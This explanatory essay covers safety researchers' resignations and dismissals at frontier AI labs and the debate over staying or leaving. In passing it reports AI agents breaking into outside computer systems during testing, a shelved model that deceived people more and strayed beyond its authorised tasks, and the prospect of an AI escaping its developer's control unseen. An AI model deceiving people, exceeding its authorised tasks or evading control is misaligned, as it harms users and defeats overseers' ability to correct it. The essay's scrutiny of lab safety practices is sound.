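Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) overstates his position by calling him the company's safety lead. In a public letter, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, including AI, and that he had seen how hard it was for people and organisations to act on their values. He did not identify a decision that he thought Anthropic had got wrong, so the letter is weak evidence for the website Future Humanism's reading of it as a warning that institutional pressure routinely overrides safety.

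Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI the same week after two years as a researcher, gave a much more specific reason, which had little to do with superintelligence. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT because she saw "a potential for manipulating users", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. People tell the chatbot about their health and relationships, and she feared that advertisers would benefit.

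The most widely read resignation came from Jacob Coxon, who had never been on a safety team. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, after a summer in which both companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during testing, he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that neither company immediately responded.

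Two senior safety researchers who remained at Anthropic then backed parts of his account, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

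These statements are in some ways better evidence than a resignation. Neither man had a departure to justify, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had little obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of its work. Both confirmed Coxon's account of the risk and of what colleagues believe, but that does not mean they agreed that Anthropic behaves irresponsibly. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, though not an unusual one. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, cited by Nolan, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked about losing control of AI.

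David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public on 3 October, in an essay for The Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the writing of its safety reports, which covered 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He said the company "has thrived by trial and error" and now moves too fast from one launch to the next (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, planning slowly and having enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He later told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's culture was broken.

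OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It had just cancelled the release of a new version of Astra, its most capable model line, after safety tests, which showed that tests could still stop a launch. But Robinson objected to the pace and habits of the whole company, and one cancelled release doesn't answer that objection.

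### Dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning and had spent time on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company accused them of leaking and describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. Silicon UK could not establish what they had allegedly leaked.

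Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that a major reason for his dismissal was a memo he sent to the board warning of weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure. The blogger Zvi was careful in *OpenAI #8* to present the details as Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

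The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026, according to KFGO, that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plans for erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

The dismissals made public on 1 October 2026 resemble Aschenbrenner's more closely. OpenAI said three employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe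 enough to use.

A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, put their side to the company's safety committees. Each had a different story:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, verbally and never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He had tried to follow its policies, which it was still developing as the investigation went on.
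- **Balesni** had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which largely means that people can check what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- **Wang** said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

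All three denied leaking a story about Astra to The Information. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*, OpenAI replied that it does not fire people for raising concerns and that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described, but it gave no details.

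OpenAI probably did not fire them merely for their opinions. All three had posted about the dangers of AI for weeks, and Korbak had written that he was very happy to be allowed to criticise the company. By their own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed that summer's petition about the pace of AI development. Korbak's narrower claim about METR has some support. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2 October 2026) reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside evaluator. But OpenAI did not link the firings to METR in its comments a week later for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

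The three feared that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to end its work with METR or narrow METR's access. OpenAI had not ended the partnership by November, when its announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments* still included METR. It is harder to find out whether METR has as much access as before, and whether OpenAI's remaining staff talk to it as freely as Korbak did.

### Moves to rivals and outside organisations

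John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, is among the eight people on Goldman's list, but he did not leave in protest. When he moved to Anthropic in August 2024, he said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He also said OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment. His statement is a reason not to assume that all 14 departures in Kokotajlo's count were protests, though a departing founder has an incentive to be polite. Schulman left Anthropic within months and joined a company started by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

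Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's safety research on mental health, left in late 2025 and also went to Anthropic. Moves like these suggest that the researchers still think safety work belongs inside a frontier lab, and perhaps that one lab does it better than another.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after six years because he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. OpenAI said it supported his decision.

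Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, and published his reasons earlier than planned after Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. He thought that just holding progress at its current pace could be a win, but doubted that politicians would act while only the companies could see what their systems were doing. He wrote that an AI could escape a company's control without the public ever knowing. He wanted companies to report incidents and near-misses, and to let independent assessors check their safety frameworks.

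### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind appears much less often in these accounts, but that does not show that fewer of its safety staff leave. Geoffrey Irving, the debate researcher, later left DeepMind for the British government's AI Safety Institute. Neel Nanda, one of the two DeepMind signers of the Right to Warn letter, said he was supporting the principle and had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers.

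The difference has several possible explanations, none well tested. DeepMind has long been part of Google and has no founding story like OpenAI's start as a nonprofit or Anthropic's break with OpenAI, so its staff may feel less betrayed by commercial pressure. Its main AGI safety team has also kept much of its leadership. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had held some British staff to non-competes of up to a year, which would give people a reason to leave on good terms. Reporters may also pay more attention to OpenAI.

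### What a list of departures leaves out

None of these companies has given a normal turnover rate for its safety staff, so it is hard to tell how unusual the departures are. Kokotajlo's figures are large enough that this matters little. If 15 per cent of a team left in an ordinary year, a group of 30 would lose about three people in eight months, and he estimated that OpenAI had lost 14. The 2026 cases are too few to stand out in the same way. Robinson and the three dismissed researchers make up about 2 per cent of the roughly 200 safety staff Kolter counted that May. At the same 15 per cent rate, OpenAI would lose about 30 a year without anything being wrong.

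Most of those 30 would never appear in the news. Some people leave quietly because they are content, and others because they have signed an agreement, want to work in the industry again or dislike publicity. Gizmodo listed Joshua Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, who both left OpenAI in July 2026, among lost safety leaders, but an exit alone isn't evidence of a complaint.

Journalists also rarely ask the people who stay for their views. Hubinger and Marks volunteered theirs during a public argument, so they may not be typical of their colleagues. Researchers who think their company is doing a decent job have little reason to post about it, and those who disagree but hope to change things from inside may have good reason to keep quiet.

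## Should safety researchers work inside these companies?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given one of the fullest explanations of why a person worried about AI would join a frontier lab. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, then left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith announced the move and described his doubts about it. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

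### The case for staying

Carlsmith argues that frontier companies can do some useful things better than anyone else. They can study alignment on the newest models and publish the results, show the public how models misbehave, and lend weight to calls for regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that the benefits probably outweigh whatever it adds to the AI race. He feels worse about today's industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he concedes that a fair comparison should include what its staff would be doing instead.

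Carlsmith's decision doesn't depend on that judgement. Someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect, by default, to help it do harm, but he thinks a person whose own work counteracts that harm can be right to join. He also disagrees with people who would put all their effort into restraining the companies from outside. A pause would mostly give researchers time to learn how to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that research.

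Carlsmith already owned shares tied to the AI industry, and the new job came with Anthropic equity. A commenter asked why someone who evaluates Claude's character should lose money if he finds it unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real but that he would accept the equity for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said that equity hardly affected their decisions. Another commenter answered that people don't notice everything that influences them, so such assurances can't settle the matter.

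In his autumn 2026 essay *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander made a broader case against the view that careful companies should stop building advanced AI even if others continue, and that worried employees should quit. He calls this view SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". His definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), applies the duty to quit even to safety researchers who think their employer is better than its rivals.

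Alexander would prefer Plan A, a pause that all the companies and governments agree to, but he expects it to fail and wants to keep Plan C as a fallback. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes the steps of Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The companies that take alignment seriously first build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe, then release it just before the others catch up. Plan C has little chance if the most careful people have already quit.

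Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause now would waste the careful companies' lead before they needed it. His argument depends on the three-year estimate, which he supports with general reasons, such as the shortage of robots and the cost of training new models. Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

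### Staying and asking for change

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory ways to control how fast AI is used to build better AI. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that the signers wanted governments to be able to slow down later but did not ask anyone to do so yet. ABC13's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) overstated the letter by presenting it as a call to slow down.

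The letter's premise is that staff who stay have credibility that outside campaigners lack, because they know the technology and would lose money if its development slowed. The signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

That support makes the letter hard to dismiss as the work of a few disgruntled people, but it also means that employees risked very little by signing. The current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 did so anonymously. The 2026 signers could put their names beside their chief executive's because they were asking only the government, not their employers, to act.

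Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Carlsmith had not signed when a commenter asked him about it. He supported the right kind of global ban but was unsure what public support should mean. Another commenter urged Anthropic's employees to start with their own company, by asking its policy team whether it shared their fears and why its lobbying didn't reflect them.

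### The case for leaving

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, wrote an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) grants that researchers have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it has to compete with the goal of shipping the next model.

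Bengio writes that for years he told himself the dangers were remote and that others would fix them in time, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He sees something similar in Jacob Coxon's description of colleagues at Anthropic, who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Carlsmith also lists this kind of motivated reasoning as a danger, and plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with him.

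Bengio's letter is partly a recruitment pitch for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that won't scheme against people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. This doesn't undermine his account of the companies, but he is not a neutral judge of where a safety researcher would be most useful.

Buterin objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He believes people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he says he learned partly from Alexander's essays. He argues that Plan C fails this test because every competitor can tell itself that it is the good one and must get ahead. He compares the plan with the cruder view that America should simply win, and concludes that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing".

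Alexander replied that he had always put a mutual pause first. If bargaining fails, he does not think the better side should surrender. He wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) responds by imagining a government that discovers two militias. One belongs to drug cartels that plan a coup, and the other plans to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Few governments would reward the second militia for its intentions.

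Alexander's comparisons work if a careful company's AI would be much safer than a rival's, because then it would be better for the careful company to win. If either company would probably lose control of the AI it built, Pace's comparison fits better, because Ukraine's army does not threaten to destroy Ukraine.

The case for staying depends partly on how much safer a careful company would be than a careless one, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careful company reaches superintelligence first, 30 per cent if a careless one does, and 5 per cent under a global pause. If a researcher stays and this raises the careful company's chance of getting there first by one percentage point, the risk falls by 0.1 points. Leaving would reduce it by about as much if it raised the chance of a pause by half a point. If the careful company's risk were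 28 per cent, staying would do only a fifth as much good. Nobody knows the real figures, but Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is a reason to doubt that the gap is large. The calculation leaves out safety research that any company could use, which may be the best reason to stay.

Geoffrey Irving, the former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause that one company starts on its own terms and ends if nobody follows. During the pause, its staff would move to alignment and products. The company would lose some of its lead but not all of it, and it would need safety researchers to stay. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the practical differences between the two camps are smaller than they look, and that moderate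 pressure on the companies to stop may help even Plan C.

### Whether safety staff can stop a release

The best recent example of safety tests stopping a launch is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

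So a safety team can stop a finished model that its company has spent heavily on and wants to sell. But customers waited only weeks for a new flagship, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The decision was also still OpenAI's to make. In Transformer, the newsletter that published Bengio's letter, Jasper Jackson argued that scrapping the model looked right but that OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to decide.

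In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities, regardless of what competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026 with version 3 of the policy, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is under control.

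Anthropic's main reason was much the same as Alexander's. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do research at the frontier. The company also said that it had been hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone.

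Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, speaking only for himself in an interview quoted under Carlsmith's post, said he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would consider what a pause could achieve, such as new laws or a pause by other companies. He could not name a test result that would settle the question.

This is a sensible way to think about pausing, but it weakens the position of safety staff. Under the 2023 policy, a researcher could point to a missing safeguard and say that the company had promised to stop. Under the new one, the researcher may also have to persuade executives that Anthropic is far enough ahead, and the executives can nearly always argue that a rival is close. Carlsmith, writing before the change, thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident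 that it would. The Astra case doesn't offer much reassurance, since OpenAI held back one model but stayed in the race.

### What a resignation changes

The 2024 departures from OpenAI and the reports about its exit agreements quickly led the company to drop its threat to former employees' vested equity. The board set up its Safety and Security Committee soon afterwards. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which protects some AI company employees who report serious dangers, much as the signers of the Right to Warn letter had wanted. The law came more than a year after the letter, so the signers can claim at most part of the credit. The resignations did not restore the Superalignment team or get it the compute that OpenAI had promised.

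Coxon reached far more people. Even Duncan (2026), whose essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* is hostile to the community that worries most about AI, tells readers new to these fears that they probably heard of them because of Coxon's resignation. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had a bill before Congress to outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. Casar now wants the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026).

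Coxon's resignation was only one cause of all this. AI agents had broken into outside computer systems that summer, and the staff letter had already put the idea of a slowdown in the news. Bengio, Altman and Amodei all addressed the UN Security Council around the start of October, but the meeting was about the incidents. Coxon probably helped turn worry about those incidents into a political demand, because he was an insider and Anthropic's own safety researchers confirmed much of what he said.

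He also provoked opposition. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of attacks on former employees and others who warn about AI, promoted largely by industry insiders and political groups. Johnston writes that the arguments in these attacks have persuaded several politicians and reached the White House. A resignation can therefore raise awareness but also make an agreed pause harder to get, which is one of Alexander's fears.

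People who quit have changed contracts, public debate and some legislators' agendas, but there is no sign so far that they have slowed AI development. Anthropic released a new flagship model, Claude Fable 5.2, two months after Coxon left.

### Who takes the empty post

People who stay often say that someone less careful would replace them. No one seems to have tested this by comparing the people who left with their successors, and the few known cases are mixed. When Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI in July 2026, Jain took over, and within three months she was explaining why the company had shelved Astra. This is one case against the assumption that replacements will give in easily to pressure. When Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left in 2024, Jakub Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist and John Schulman took over Leike's alignment work. But OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, and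 Schulman left that August.

For safety researchers, the greater danger may be that the company closes their team. Researchers who make models more capable, as Coxon did, are probably easier to replace. A commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year, which should attract plenty of applicants. If a company can fill such a job quickly, quitting slows the work very little, though staying doesn't make it much safer either.

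Where a researcher goes also matters. Bengio says that LawZero and similar organisations are short of people. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too large a share of the field's talent, which could lead researchers to think alike and hesitate to criticise the company. He admits that he is adding to the problem. A safety researcher at Anthropic has many colleagues who could continue the work, so moving to a small organisation may help it more than it hurts Anthropic.

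### Whether a careful company slows the race

Some critics call Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists, meaning people who sped AI up while talking about safety. Their best evidence is the founders' work at OpenAI. Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish helped write the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed competitors how to get better models by spending more. Brown and Ben Mann also helped write the GPT-3 paper.

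Amodei's group very likely brought the race forward, though nobody can say by how many years. One defence of its work is that somebody else would soon have done the same, but Karen Hao's reporting in *Empire of AI* casts doubt on that. After OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, urged his division to combine its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Hao concludes that no other company in Silicon Valley or China put unlimited money into scaling until then.

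The record since 2021 is more mixed. Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back until the following March, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Anthropic can fairly cite this as restraint, but it gave the world only a few extra months because OpenAI did not wait. Anthropic has competed hard ever since. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first among public models. Holding that position puts pressure on rivals, whatever Anthropic intends.

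Anthropic's remaining defence is that the race would now continue without it, and that a careful company at the front can improve other companies' practices and speak to governments with authority. Carlsmith accepts most of this, but is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. Anthropic's removal of its pledge suggests that his wariness was justified. On balance, Anthropic has probably made AI arrive sooner. Whether its safety work has been worth that depends on how much the work reduces the danger, which nobody can yet measure.

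That history matters more for someone who trains larger models than for someone who tests them for deception. The two kinds of work are not always easy to separate. Learning from human feedback, for example, was safety work that also helped make ChatGPT possible. Carlsmith thinks parts of the safety community have worried too much about such side effects.

### What outsiders can do

In 2023, researchers who left these companies often gave up work they could not do elsewhere. For example, the weak-to-strong experiment required training copies of GPT-4, which only OpenAI could do.

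Both companies have since given some outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI gave access to four organisations, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

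An evaluator with this access has an advantage over a safety team because it can check a company's claims without owning its shares or reporting to its executives. Redactions may be harmless if they cover only trade secrets, but readers can't judge what a company has removed. A requested delay could also hold back a warning until after a model's release.

Evaluators also depend on staff who will tell them where to look. Tomek Korbak, for example, was METR's contact at OpenAI until the company fired him. If careful employees all left, evaluators would lose the people most likely to help them and would have nobody to act on their findings. METR can report that a model deceives its users, but it cannot retrain the model.

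METR and OpenAI's assessors work inside these companies by invitation and lack the legal right that bank examiners have to inspect a bank without its consent.
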